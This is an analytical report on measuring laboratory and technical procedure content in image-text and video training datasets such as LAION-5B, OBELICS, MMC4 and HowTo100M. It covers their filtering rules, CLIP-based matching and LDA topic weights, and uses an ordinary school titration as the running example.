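# Laboratory and technical procedure content in web-scale image-text and video training datasets

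## What is being counted, and in which kinds of dataset

Vision-language models, which take in images or video along with text, learn from large collections of captioned photographs, illustrated pages and narrated videos that their developers gather mostly from the public web. The open collections range from about a million videos to several billion captioned images, and each includes some material from laboratories, chemistry lessons and engineering workshops. The amount of such material is a separate question from how much of it shows or explains how to do something. Nobody seems to have published an audit of either, so the available figures come from studies with other aims.

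Interest in this content comes largely from AI safety. Developers try to keep hazardous technical knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data, and their publicly described methods mostly work on text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) screened documents with a keyword list and a text classifier, trained text-only models on what remained, and left models that also handle images to future work. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list extending such curation to other languages and media as an unsolved problem. Image collections also have safety filters, but these usually target other material. *MONET* (2026), for instance, describes detectors for "not safe for work" pictures. Judging how much a text filter covers therefore requires knowing roughly what the images and videos contain.

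A high count of technical content, such as chemistry images, does not show that a dataset is dangerous. Nearly all such content is school chemistry, product photography, repair advice, published research and similar material, and a model trained without it would be worse at ordinary work. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested filters for weapons-related text and treated general chemistry and biology as knowledge to preserve. With their chosen filter, a model's margin above chance on hazardous questions fell by a third, while its score on ordinary natural science showed no significant drop.

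### One titration in three kinds of dataset

Titration is a convenient example. To find the strength of an acid, a student measures some into a flask, adds a few drops of indicator dye, and runs in an alkali of known strength from a burette (a graduated glass tube with a tap) until the colour changes permanently. The student then calculates the acid's strength from the volume of alkali used. Suppose a teacher describes this procedure on a web page, with a photograph of the flask under the burette, and also posts a narrated video of it.

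The simplest datasets store pairs of one image and one short text. The text is usually alt-text, which the author of a web page attaches to an image for screen readers and for browsers that cannot display it. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of 5.85 billion such pairs. The teacher's page would enter as the photograph plus something like "acid base titration pink flask". The dataset would omit the method, which the teacher wrote out in the paragraphs below the photograph.

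Interleaved documents keep much more. *OBELICS* (2023) contains 141 million web pages, each stored as text passages and images in their original order. The median document has one image and 677 tokens, the units in which a language model reads text, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. This format keeps the titration page nearly whole, though some content may be lost because the cleaning rules for *OBELICS* remove the HTML elements that hold list items and tables. The rules remove list items because they often contain navigation menus, and tables because they are hard to turn into running text. However, numbered instructions on the web are frequently stored in those same list elements. If the software follows its written description, a method loses its steps if they are formatted as a numbered list but keeps them if they are typed as ordinary paragraphs.

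*Multimodal C4* (Zhu, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) describes MMC4, the other early open collection of this kind. Zhu and colleagues started from an existing text corpus, retrieved images from the original web pages, and used a matching algorithm to place each image beside a sentence. The flask photograph might therefore appear next to "the solution turns pink" even if the teacher had put it at the top of the page. MMC4 contains 101.2 million documents and 571 million images. In a hand check of 200 documents, Zhu and colleagues judged that about 80% of the images fit their assigned sentences well.

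*HowTo100M* (Miech, Zhukov and colleagues, 2019) divides 1.22 million narrated YouTube videos into clips, one for each line of subtitles. Most of the subtitles are automatic speech transcripts. An average video lasts six and a half minutes and yields 110 clips, each with about four seconds of footage and about four words, excluding common words such as "the". In a titration video, one clip might show the tap turning while the teacher says to add the solution drop by drop, and the next might show the tap still turning while the teacher asks viewers to subscribe. Miech and colleagues checked 400 random clips and found that at least one object or action in the caption was visible in 51% of them. A count based on transcripts can therefore differ from one based on images, even for the same clips.

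### Subject matter, procedure and depiction

"Laboratory content" can mean at least three things, and the published figures rarely measure the same one.

Technical subject matter is material about laboratory science, chemistry or engineering, whether or not it explains how to do anything. Procedural content gives the ordered steps of a task and what a person needs to carry them out. A depicted procedure is an image or clip that shows someone performing a step, whatever the accompanying text says. The categories overlap, but none contains the others.

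| Item | Technical subject matter | Procedural content | Depicted procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of titration, with a chemist's portrait | Yes | No | No |
| Titration worksheet with quantities and steps, no pictures | Yes | Yes | No |
| Photograph of a hand on a burette tap, captioned "science student" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bread recipe with a photograph of kneading | No | Yes | Yes |

Some cases are hard to classify. A research article that mentions titrating a sample against sodium hydroxide, but doesn't explain how, counts only as subject matter under the definition above. A photograph of a clean burette on a shelf shows equipment but no step of a procedure. The student photograph in the table causes the most trouble in practice, because nothing in its caption links it to chemistry, and a program that reads only the caption would probably classify it under education.

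### Units

A percentage also needs a denominator, which can be documents, images, text tokens, video clips or hours of footage. A share of one cannot be converted into a share of another without further information.

Take an invented collection of 100 web pages. Two are laboratory manuals with 20 images each, and the other 98 have one image each. The manuals make up 2% of the documents but 40 of the 138 images, or 29%. The general relation is

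share of images = share of documents × (mean images per technical document ÷ mean images per document)

which here gives 2% × 20 ÷ 1.38. The first of those two means is the one that nobody reports, because finding it would require someone to have identified the technical documents already. The same holds for tokens, with document length in place of image count.

Real collections show the effect on a smaller scale. Miech and colleagues sort their material into twelve categories and give separate totals for tasks, videos and clips. The largest category has 49% of the tasks, 41% of the videos and 40% of the clips. The smallest has about 0.25% of the tasks and 0.4% of the videos. That gap is small in absolute terms, but for anyone interested in a rare subject, the share measured in videos is more than 50% higher than the share measured in tasks.

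Repeated images can also change the count, depending on whether a stock photograph of a flask that appears on nine pages is counted once or nine times. *OBELICS* reports that 84.3% of its images are unique, compared with 60.6% of those in MMC4.

### Where the pages come from

Most of the image datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The organisation behind it has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. Schuhmann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recent snapshots contained around 3 billion pages each. MMC4 uses the April 2019 snapshot, and *OBELICS* uses 25 snapshots from February 2020 to early 2023.

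A dataset keeps only a small, selected part of the web, so its composition differs from the web's. *OBELICS* started with text from 41.2 billion documents and kept 141 million, after removing other languages, duplicates, pages without usable images, and text that looked machine-made or too unlike Wikipedia. Such rules may well treat technical pages differently from news. For example, one rule discards paragraphs with a high proportion of special characters, which could include paragraphs full of chemical formulas.

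### CLIP similarity

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs to recognise which texts belong with which images. It turns an image into a list of numbers and a text into another list of the same length. The CLIP similarity of the two is the cosine of the angle between these lists, treated as vectors:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

where u stands for the image and v for the text. A higher score means a better match. Schuhmann and colleagues used the score as a sieve. They dropped every English pair below 0.28 and every other pair below 0.26, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates. Zhu and colleagues used it for placing pictures beside sentences, and threw out any picture that failed to reach 0.15 with at least one sentence on its page.

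The CLIP score measures how well a text matches an image, but not whether the text explains anything. For a teacher's photograph of a titration, the caption "titration flask" can score higher than a careful paragraph on reading the burette at eye level. Filtering by this score may also introduce bias. If CLIP recognises an unusual piece of apparatus poorly, correct captions for it may fall below the cutoff, making the apparatus rarer in the dataset than it was among the candidates.

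### Caption matching

The easiest way to estimate how common a concept is in a collection of billions of image-text pairs is to count the captions that name it. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) do this in three steps in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*. They first use a language model to list the concept's different names, so that a search for "tiger" also covers "Panthera tigris". They then use a plain text search to collect every caption containing one of those names. Finally, they use a second language model to check each caption against a definition and discard false matches, such as captions about tiger sharks or the golfer Tiger Woods. The method uses only the captions, so for the 400-million-pair version of LAION it needs about 60 gigabytes of text instead of roughly 10 terabytes of data.

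"Titration" would need the same care, since doctors also use the word for adjusting the dose of a drug. The last step handles such errors fairly well. Parashar and colleagues adjusted their definitions until more than 85% of the retrieved captions in a small hand-checked sample were correct. That figure measures precision, the share of matches that are right, but not how many relevant images the search missed. For example, the search would miss a photograph of a titration captioned "science student". Many captions of laboratory work name the occasion or the product on sale, so the misses could easily outnumber the false matches.

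### Topic models and topic weight

Interleaved documents have enough text for another method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). LDA is a statistical model that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over words. The analyst chooses the number of topics, and the program searches for the topics and mixtures that best account for which words occur together in which documents. It outputs a list of characteristic words for each topic and the share of each topic in each document, with the shares for a document adding up to 1. A person then reads each word list and chooses a label for the topic, such as "chemistry" for "acid, solution, reaction, sample".

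The topic weight is the average of those shares. For a collection of D documents, where θ(d, k) is the share of topic k in document d, the weight of topic k is

w(k) = [θ(1, k) + θ(2, k) + … + θ(D, k)] ÷ D

Suppose a collection has three documents, with chemistry shares of 0.9, 0 and 0. The weight of chemistry is the average, 0.9 ÷ 3 = 0.30, or 30%, and one document in three is about chemistry. If the shares are instead 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the weight is still 30%, but no document is even half about chemistry. Most readers want to know how many documents are about a subject, and that cannot be worked out from the topic weight alone. The weight is not the subject's share of the text either, because the average counts a ten-line notice and a long manual equally.

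Papers do not always specify which quantity they report. The tables in *OBELICS* have a "Ratio" column, which the text describes as estimated proportions. These are most naturally read as topic weights, but they could also be the share of documents in which each topic is the largest. The ratios in the 20-topic version add up to 100%, which would be true of either.

LDA also ignores word order. Shuffling the sentences in the teacher's instructions would leave their topic shares unchanged, and a history of titration with similar vocabulary would get nearly the same shares. LDA can therefore roughly estimate how much of the text is about technical subjects, but it cannot identify procedural content, which depends on the order of the steps. It also uses only text, so it cannot detect procedures shown in images.

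## MMC4: a 30-topic estimate and a list of websites

For MMC4, Zhu and colleagues published a table of 30 topics and lists of the websites that supplied the most pages and images. Both reflect the researchers' rules for building the collection, some of which probably remove laboratory material more often than other material.

### From a text corpus to illustrated pages

The text comes from C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, an English collection that an earlier team made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes its cleaning rules. One rule deletes every line that lacks closing punctuation or has fewer than three words. This removes menus, but also equipment lists ("burette, 50 ml") and short instructions such as "Swirl gently." Another rule discards any page containing a word from a list of obscenities.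 By Dodge and colleagues' counts, that rule removed about 8% of C4's pages but 21% of its tokens, so the discarded pages were on average more than three times as long as those kept. Long manuals are more likely to be discarded than short notices because they contain more words.

To add pictures, Zhu and colleagues collected the addresses of JPEG and PNG images from each page's crawl record, skipping any address that contained a word like "logo" or "button". Many line drawings on the web are GIF or SVG files, so this step left out some circuit diagrams and chemical structures. The team downloaded the images in mid-to-late 2022, more than three years after the crawl, and dropped every page without a working image. This left 115 million of C4's 365 million pages.

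They then removed repeated images, images less than 150 pixels wide or high, and images with one side more than twice as long as the other. The size rule mostly catches icons, and the shape rule mostly catches banner advertisements. But the shape rule would also remove a photograph cropped closely around a burette, which is a long, thin tube, or a wide drawing of a chemical reaction. A filter for sexual images removed roughly another tenth. These steps and the matching described next reduced 1.37 billion images to 571 million.

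### Assigning images to sentences

C4's cleaning rules had already deleted parts of each page, so Zhu and colleagues did not rely on an image's original position. Instead they computed the CLIP similarity between every image and every sentence on the page. After applying the 0.15 cutoff, they chose the set of matches with the highest total score. If M(i, j) is the similarity of image i and sentence j, and x(i, j) is 1 when the two go together and 0 otherwise, the program solves

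maximise the sum of M(i, j) × x(i, j) over all images and sentences,

on condition that no image and no sentence has more than one partner. If a page has more images than sentences, each leftover image goes to the sentence it resembles most.

Suppose the teacher's titration page has three photographs. The one beside sentence 1 shows a student filling the burette through a funnel, the one beside sentence 2 shows a dropper above a colourless flask, and the one beside sentence 4 shows a pink flask under the burette. The scores below are invented.

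| Sentence | Funnel | Dropper | Pink flask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fill the burette with sodium hydroxide solution. | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 2. Add three drops of indicator to the acid in the flask. | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 3. Open the burette tap slowly and swirl the flask. | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 4. Stop when the pink colour no longer fades. | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

All three photographs pass the cutoff. Each scores highest with sentence 3, which mentions both the burette and the flask, but only one photograph can go there. The highest-scoring of the 24 possible arrangements puts the funnel at sentence 1, the pink flask at sentence 2 and the dropper at sentence 3, for a total of 0.26 + 0.28 + 0.28 = 0.82. The teacher's own arrangement totals 0.26 + 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.75. The finished document therefore keeps the written steps in order but shows the pink flask before the student has opened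 the tap, and the instruction to stop has no picture.

The documentation for MMC4, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, includes a real example of this. It gives the scores for two images and three sentences from a page about a Honda's door locks. Both images score highest with the second sentence. The program assigns that sentence to the image numbered 91 and the third sentence to the image numbered 90, for a total of 0.600, because the reverse would total 0.579. If the file numbers follow the order of the original page, MMC4 has swapped the two images.

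CLIP is particularly weak at matching images to the steps of a procedure because, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *CoMM*, it learned from captions. Captions tend to describe visible objects, whereas the text of a step describes progress from the step before. Test results fit this explanation. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Multimodal Links in Multi-image, Multi-sentence Documents*, Hessel, Lee and Mimno (2019) assembled sets of documents with known correct matches and measured how often a program's most confident match in each document was right. When Zhu and colleagues ran CLIP on these sets, it scored 95.7% on ordinary captioned photographs, 70.7% on recipes and 57.6% on do-it-yourself projects from Reddit. It did worst on the do-it-yourself projects, which are the closest of these sets to workshop instructions. Some of the errors are harmless, though. In one recipe, Hessel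 and colleagues' own program paired a picture of maple syrup with a sentence about syrup, which counted as wrong because the cook had put the picture elsewhere.

Chen, Li and colleagues also compared the order of images across datasets. Their score is roughly the average similarity of neighbouring images minus the average similarity of all pairs, so it is high when each picture follows from the one before. MMC4 scored 0.21 and *OBELICS*, which keeps the original page order, scored 1.00. The score requires at least three images and the median MMC4 document has two, so the comparison leaves out at least half of the collection. In the same study, a language model rated the fit between images and text at 6.5 out of 10 for MMC4 and 5.0 for *OBELICS*, as one would expect from a method that matches images to the best-fitting sentence and ignores sequence.

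Much stronger models can restore the original order of a document's images only some of the time. In *COHERENCE*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) shuffled the images in illustrated documents and tested whether models could put them back in order. On science projects from the how-to website Instructables, the best model they tested, GPT-5.4, placed every image correctly in 68% of documents. They had removed documents that were too easy or too hard for models, so the success rate on ordinary pages could be quite different.

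### Thirty topics

Zhu and colleagues fitted an LDA model with 30 topics to a random sample of 22,000 documents. GPT-4 then named each topic from its 20 most characteristic words. These are the topics closest to technical or procedural material, with their topic weights:

| Topic | Weight | Some of the top words |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1.43% | data, download, research, analysis, cells, memory |
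| Education | 2.39% | students, school, learning, skills, training |
| Engineering | 2.81% | water, energy, power, temperature, heat, gas, solar |
| Automotive | 3.20% | car, vehicle, camera, engine, phone |
| Food | 3.31% | food, add, recipe, minutes, chocolate |
| Technology | 4.89% | page, app, site, download, website |

Research has the lowest weight of the 30 topics. Engineering is also below the average of 3.33%, and the two topics' combined weight is 4.24%.

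Neither label describes its topic very well. The Research topic clearly includes some scientific writing, since its top words include "study", "cells" and "al", presumably from "et al." But "download" and "memory" look more like words from software pages and computer specifications. The words under Engineering would fit a lesson on thermodynamics, an advertisement for solar panels or advice on central heating equally well. None of the ten words published for either topic names a piece of laboratory equipment or an action such as weighing, filtering or soldering.

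Laboratory pages can also add to the weight of other topics. The model has no chemistry topic, so it would divide the titration page among other topics. "Results" would count towards Research, "students" towards Education, "water" towards Engineering, and "add" and "minutes" towards Food. The true share of laboratory material could therefore be above or below 1.43%. I would guess it is below, because research articles, software and medical studies are much more common on the web than laboratory exercises, but I can't confirm this from the table.

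The 1.43% figure is a topic weight, so multiplying it by the number of documents would not give a count of research pages. The weight would also change with the number of topics in the model, as the tables for *OBELICS* show.

The Food topic has the most obviously procedural words in the table, with "add", "recipe" and "minutes" among its first four. Much of the step-by-step material in MMC4 may well be about cooking.

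### Websites as a measure

A list of websites avoids the problem of mixed topics, but the reader has to guess a page's subject from its site's name. Zhu and colleagues list the 50 largest sources of documents and the 50 largest sources of images, and three entries are especially relevant.

The academic publisher Springer supplies 0.0993% of documents, or about 100,000, just behind the BBC at the top of the list. Springer publishes in law and history as well as chemistry, and the free page for an article often contains little more than an abstract. A chemistry abstract is technical, but it seldom explains how to carry out the experiment.

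A site with "wiringdiagram" in its address supplies 0.0429% of documents, or about 43,000. These pages might explain how to connect a light switch, or they might be machine-made to attract visitors from search engines. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an analysis of ten large training collections, found clusters of near-identical template pages in C4, along with text probably written for search engines.

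The third entry, wikiHow, publishes illustrated instructions, mostly for everyday tasks. It hosts 0.1106% of MMC4's images, or about 630,000. It is not among the 50 largest sources of documents, so its share of documents is at most 0.0223%, the share of the fiftieth-largest source. Its share of images is therefore at least about five times its share of documents, and counting images instead of pages gives illustrated instructions much more weight. If all the images belong to wikiHow's own articles, those articles average at least 28 images each, compared with between five and six for MMC4 as a whole.

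The larger problem is that such lists cover little of the collection. The documents come from 6.0 million domains, half of which supply two documents or fewer. The list names the 50 largest, which together supply only 1.84% of the documents. A school chemistry department's site or a hobbyist's electronics page would almost certainly not be on the list.

The technical share of the top 50 websites would also be a misleading estimate for the whole dataset, because the largest domains differ from the rest. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) had people label the largest domains in C4 and two similar collections, as well as a random sample of 2,000 domains. News sites, encyclopedias and social media were prominent among the largest domains, whereas the random sample had many blogs, shops and websites of organisations. Their random sample is a better design, but their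 labels record a site's purpose, such as "academic" or "e-commerce", rather than its subject.

The ranking also depends on whether it counts pages or tokens. According to *What's In My Big Data?*, *The New York Times* has the most pages in C4, while Google's patent site has the most tokens. Dodge and colleagues also ranked Google's patent site first by tokens and found a second patent site in the top ten. Patents are long and highly technical, yet no patent site is among MMC4's 50 largest sources of documents. This may be because the list counts pages. Patent pages may also have been excluded because their images were lost during the download.

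Image addresses are even less informative. The blog host Blogspot stores 8.7% of all the images and Amazon's cloud service stores another 2.2%, and images on either could show anything.

### The stricter "core" subset

Zhu and colleagues also released a smaller version, MMC4-core, with 7.3 million documents and 29.9 million images. Each document has 4 to 40 sentences and 2 to 15 images, and at least three quarters of its images have a similarity above 0.25 with their assigned sentences. They published website lists for this subset but no topic table. If a site is missing from a list, its share is at most that of the site in fiftieth place.

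| Site | What the share counts | Full set | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer | Documents | 0.0993% | at most 0.0312% |
| Wiring-diagram site | Documents | 0.0429% | at most 0.0312% |
| Teachers Pay Teachers (classroom materials) | Documents | 0.0236% | 0.1116% |
| Phys.org (science news) | Documents | at most 0.0223% | 0.0383% |
| wikiHow | Images | 0.1106% | at most 0.0644% |
| eHow (how-to articles) | Images | at most 0.0742% | 0.1163% |

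The changes go in both directions, so the table does not show whether the core subset is more or less technical overall. The rules probably explain some of the changes. If wikiHow articles average 28 or more images, the limit of 15 would exclude many of them, along with any long, fully illustrated laboratory exercise. Springer's pages probably fail because an abstract with a picture of a journal cover has too few images or too weak a match between image and text. Teachers Pay Teachers is a marketplace whose pages combine a short description with pictures of the product, which suits the rules well, but a page advertising a worksheet need not include its instructions.

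### The hand check

The closest thing to a direct audit of MMC4 is the hand check of 200 random documents, which contained 836 images. Zhu and colleagues judged that 87.7% of the images were on the topic of their document and 80.4% fitted their assigned sentence well. They counted an image as aligned if it had a direct and relevant relationship to the sentence. The misplaced pink flask in the titration example would probably pass this test, because the sentence beside it mentions a flask. The 80.4% could therefore include many images placed at the wrong step of a procedure.

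The team also noted faces (in 28.3% of images), watermarks, logos, advertisements and duplicates. It did not record what the documents were about or whether an image showed someone carrying out a task. Adding both to the same spreadsheet would have given a first direct estimate of technical subject matter and depicted procedures, although 200 documents are too few to measure anything rare.

The check is no longer straightforward to repeat on the same collection. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the institute that hosted MMC4 accidentally deleted the original copies in February 2025, and only the "fewer faces" versions have since returned. The larger of these has 77.7 million documents and 375 million images. Zhu and colleagues made it by removing every image in which a classifier flagged a possible face, preferring to remove too many images rather than too few. This would usually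 keep a close-up of hands on a burette but often remove a photograph of a student at the bench, so an audit of the remaining files would probably find fewer depicted procedures than the original contained.

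## OBELICS: how the number of topics changes the answer

MMC4 has one topic table, so a reader cannot tell how much its figures depend on the choice of 30 topics. *OBELICS* has two tables, one with 20 topics and one with 200. The 20-topic table has no topic for science or chemistry. In the 200-topic table, technical topics have a combined weight of 0.35% to 3.51%, depending on which ones count as technical.

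Researchers at the AI company Hugging Face and two universities built OBELICS to train IDEFICS, a vision-language model with 80 billion parameters. Its 141 million pages contain 353 million images and 115 billion tokens of text.

### From 41.2 billion documents to 141 million

A language classifier removed the 63.6% of the original 41.2 billion documents that were not in English, leaving about 15 billion. Removing near-duplicates and low-quality text then reduced these to 1.1 billion. A statistical classifier checked quality by comparing the words on a page with those in curated collections such as Wikipedia and those in ordinary Common Crawl pages. A page stayed if the classifier gave it at least an even chance of coming from a curated collection.

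The next step simplified each page's HTML by keeping only the elements on a fixed list. Besides the list items and tables mentioned earlier, this removed two other elements that matter for technical pages: preformatted text, which programmers use for blocks of code, and the standard markup for equations. The software also strips the formatting from subscripts and superscripts but keeps their characters. This does little harm to a chemical formula, but a concentration of 10⁻³ becomes "10-3".

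The developers then tried to download 3.6 billion images and succeeded with 55%. They applied the same minimum size and maximum elongation as MMC4 and accepted only JPEG, PNG and WebP files, so OBELICS also lacks close crops of a burette and circuit diagrams in GIF format. They also dropped every page that had no images left or more than 30. This excludes any laboratory worksheet without pictures, however detailed its method, and can exclude guides with a photograph for every step.

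The text filters, described in the next part, left 365 million documents. Most of the further reduction to 141 million came from removing repeated material. The developers deleted images that appeared more than ten times in the whole collection, which would include a popular stock photograph of a flask. They also deleted any paragraph with at least three identical copies on the same website, which removed about 15% of the text. This rule mainly targets phrases such as "Share on Facebook", but it would also remove "Wear goggles throughout this experiment" if a school put that line on every handout.

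### The text filters

The developers applied most of their text rules twice, first to each paragraph and then to what remained of the document. These are the cutoffs that matter most for a protocol:

| Property | Paragraph | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 4 to 1,000 | 10 to 2,000 |
| Stop words | at least 30% | at least 35% |
| Special characters | at most 30% | at most 27.5% |
| Repeated word sequences | at most 10% | at most 20% |
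| Common words | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Perplexity | at most 1,500 | at most 1,500 |

The length limits exclude both very short steps and very long documents. A typical research article runs to several thousand words, so its full text would exceed the 2,000-word limit, while its abstract could pass. The same limit would remove a complete laboratory manual published as a single page, but a manual with a separate page for each experiment would be more likely to pass.

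Stop words are common grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "into". Lists of search terms contain few of them, so the developers treated a low share of stop words as a sign of machine-generated text. But people writing laboratory notes also leave them out.

The effect of the special-character rule depends on which characters count as special. A comparable filter described in Alibaba Cloud's documentation counts spaces, digits, punctuation marks and symbols. If *OBELICS* uses a similar definition, ordinary prose is already about 20% special characters, nearly all of them spaces. A paragraph could then include some quantities and still pass the filter, but an equation would put it over the limit.

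The repetition rule could affect a protocol that repeats the same instruction for several samples. The common-word rule is less strict than it sounds, because a word counts as "common" if it occurs at least twice in a set of 10 million web documents, as "burette" and "titrate" almost certainly do.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a statistical language model, in this case one that learned from Wikipedia. Hugging Face hosts the code of an earlier set of filters, from which the developers adapted most of theirs. It calculates

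perplexity = 10^(−S ÷ N)

where S is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the pieces of the text, and N is the number of pieces. A perplexity of 1,500 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,500 equally likely pieces.

That code changes every digit to a zero before scoring, so 25 ml and 31 ml are scored the same and an unusual quantity doesn't count against a paragraph. An unusual word can still make a paragraph fail, especially a short one. Suppose the model gives one technical word a probability of 1 in 10 million and every other piece 1 in 300. A paragraph of 5 pieces then has a perplexity of about 2,400 and fails, while one of 20 pieces has a perplexity of about 500 and passes.

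The choice of Wikipedia may also favour description over instruction, because its articles explain what titration is but rarely how to do it. The developers scored 100,000 documents from each of several collections and found that OBELICS was closer to Wikipedia, on average, than C4 or MMC4 were.

### A titration in sentences and in shorthand

The following test applies three of the rules to two invented versions of the same titration. The results are inferred from the published cutoffs, not measured. The test assumes that each step is an ordinary paragraph, that spaces and digits count as special characters, and that the software ignores standalone numbers when counting words, as the earlier code would under that definition of special characters.

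| Step | Words | Stop words | Special characters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a pipette to put 25 ml of the acid into a clean flask. | 13 | 46% | 28% | Kept |
| Add three drops of the indicator and swirl the flask. | 10 | 40% | 19% | Kept |
| Open the tap slowly and stop when the pink colour lasts for 30 seconds. | 13 | 38% | 23% | Kept |
| To find the strength of the acid, multiply the volume of alkali by its strength and divide by the volume of the acid. | 23 | 57% | 21% | Kept |
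| Pipette 25 ml HCl into flask. | 5 | 20% | 28% | Removed |
| Add 3 drops indicator. | 3 | 0% | 23% | Removed |
| Titrate to pink, 30 sec. | 4 | 25% | 33% | Removed |
| Acid: 0.1 × 24.6 ÷ 25 = 0.098 mol/l. | 2 | 0% | 78% | Removed |

The version in full sentences passes the filters at both levels. As a document, it has 47% stop words and 23% special characters. The filters remove every line of the shorthand version, mostly because of its style. The calculation is the only line that fails badly because of its symbols. Joining the four short lines into one paragraph would meet the minimum length, but only 2 of its 14 words would be stop words.

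These rules probably don't single out laboratory work, since a recipe in the same clipped style would also fail them. But if a page explains the theory of titration in three well-written paragraphs and then gives the method in shorthand, the filters would keep the theory and delete the method. A topic model would still classify the page as chemistry, even though the page would no longer explain how to do a titration.

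How often this happens on real pages is unknown, but someone could measure it because Hugging Face has published the code for each stage of the construction, including a viewer that shows what a given threshold removes.

### Twenty topics

The developers trained both topic models on 100,000 random documents. In the 20-topic version, these are the topics most likely to include technical or procedural material:

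| Topic | Ratio | Some of the related words |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 2.08% | food, beer, wine, restaurant, sugar |
| Health | 3.0% | medical, patients, disease, study, research |
| Climate | 3.46% | water, energy, species, space, gas, carbon |
| Automotive | 4.18% | car, design, power, system, engine, battery |
| Education | 5.11% | school, students, university, program |

MMC4's 30-topic model had a topic called Research, at 1.43%, but the nearest equivalents here are Climate and Health, and neither gives a usable estimate. The words under Climate suggest pages on wildlife, astronomy, solar panels and global warming, perhaps with some chemistry. Climate and Health total 6.46%, but much of that is probably news about the weather, hospitals and disease.

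A model with only 20 topics, whose average weight is 5%, is unlikely to give a small subject its own topic. The program fits the set of topics that best accounts for the words in the whole sample, and splitting a large subject usually improves the fit more than isolating a small one. The 20-topic model has two topics for sport, at 3.75% and 5.67%, and none for science.

### Two hundred topics

With 200 topics the average weight falls to 0.5%, and several technical subjects appear separately. These eight are the most relevant:

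| Topic | Ratio | Some of the related words |
|---|---|---|
| Physical/Quantum Sciences | 0.35% | water, chemical, material, quantum, temperature |
| Medical Research | 0.41% | cancer, cells, gene, protein, bacteria |
| Scientific Research | 0.41% | study, researchers, found, results, risk |
| Academic Research | 0.66% | university, professor, institute, degree |
| Electronic Devices | 0.41% | battery, signal, electrical, switch, sensor |
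| Technological Systems | 0.68% | system, technology, performance, quality |
| Industrial Production | 0.28% | mining, factory, steel, equipment, coal |
| Data Modeling | 0.31% | data, model, function, values, problem |

The narrowest count includes only Physical/Quantum Sciences, at 0.35%. Adding Medical Research and Scientific Research gives 0.35% + 0.41% + 0.41% = 1.17%. All eight topics total 3.51%, about ten times the narrowest count, even though the sample and the model are the same.

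The tenfold range comes from the decision about what to count, and sampling error explains almost none of it. For a weight of 0.35% in a random sample of 100,000 documents, chance would typically move the figure by no more than about 0.04 percentage points in either direction. Refitting the model from a different starting point could also change the topics themselves, but the table doesn't show by how much. A broader definition of engineering could add Software Development (0.67%), Computer Hardware (0.41%) and Automotive Industry (1.21%), which would raise the total from 3.51% to 5.80%.

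Each of the three readings has problems. The 0.35% topic is the only one of the eight with "chemical" among its listed words, but it also has "quantum", "radiation" and "pollution", so it mixes chemistry with physics and environmental news. The words under Scientific Research read more like press coverage of studies than the studies themselves. This fits the list of the 100 largest sources, which news sites dominate. The *Daily Mail* is the largest, with 434,498 pages, nearly three times as many as Wikipedia, the second largest. Academic Research may be largely about universities as institutions, and Industrial Production about mining companies and their output. Including these two topics broadens the estimate but probably makes it less specific to laboratory work.

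The same list of websites offers little direct help. It includes Marked by Teachers, a site of students' coursework that supplies 48,994 pages, some of which may well be write-ups of school experiments. Neither wikiHow nor Springer is on the list, so each supplies at most 46,106 pages, or 0.033% of OBELICS.

The number of topics hardly matters for some subjects, such as food. The 20-topic model gives Food 2.08%. The 200-topic model divides similar material among Culinary Delights (0.88%), Gastronomy Scene (0.44%), Diet and Nutrition (0.38%) and Alcohol and Beverages (0.38%), which also add up to 2.08%. The exact match must be partly luck, because the two models are separate and the finer topics are not subdivisions of the coarser ones. But food was large and distinctive enough to have its own topic in both models, whereas physical science had one only in the 200-topic model.

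More topics might eventually separate chemistry from physics, but the resulting categories would not necessarily be sensible. The 200-topic table already includes "Firearms and Malaysia", "Israel and Fishing", and "Tobacco and Cookies", which combines smoking with website cookie consent notices. The sums above group topics by their labels, which may describe only part of the material.

The ratios are probably topic weights. If so, the physical science content is equivalent to about 490,000 documents (0.35% of 141 million), spread over an unknown number of pages.

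### Where instructions may be

None of the eight technical topics measures procedural content. Their word lists contain no verbs for practical laboratory or workshop work, such as "pour", "heat", "stir" or "solder". The 200-topic model also seems to use a placeholder for digits, since its lists contain entries such as "NUMgb" for a phone's memory, so 25 ml and 250 ml would look the same. No list contains an amount in millilitres, so quantities of liquid are not prominent enough to characterise any topic.

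Instructions could be contributing to several more general topics:

| Topic | Ratio | Some of the related words | Possible sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culinary Delights | 0.88% | recipe, bread, add, butter | Recipes, food writing |
| Essential Skills | 0.84% | make, need, best, help | How-to guides, career advice, travel tips |
| Software Development | 0.67% | code, file, run, install | Installation guides, product news |
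| Dimensions and Positioning | 0.47% | side, top, cut, line, front | Woodworking, sewing, product reviews |
| Actions and Movements | 0.12% | take, move, next, start | Exercises, game guides, stories |

The possible sources of each topic are guesses based on its words. The words in Essential Skills would suit an article on preparing for a job interview as well as one on soldering, so the topic is an unreliable measure of procedural content, even though it looks like the most obvious one. Dimensions and Positioning looks more promising for workshop material because it includes "cut", "line", "size" and "using", though a description of a handbag could also use all four. The sum of the five weights would mean very little because each topic also covers pages without any steps.

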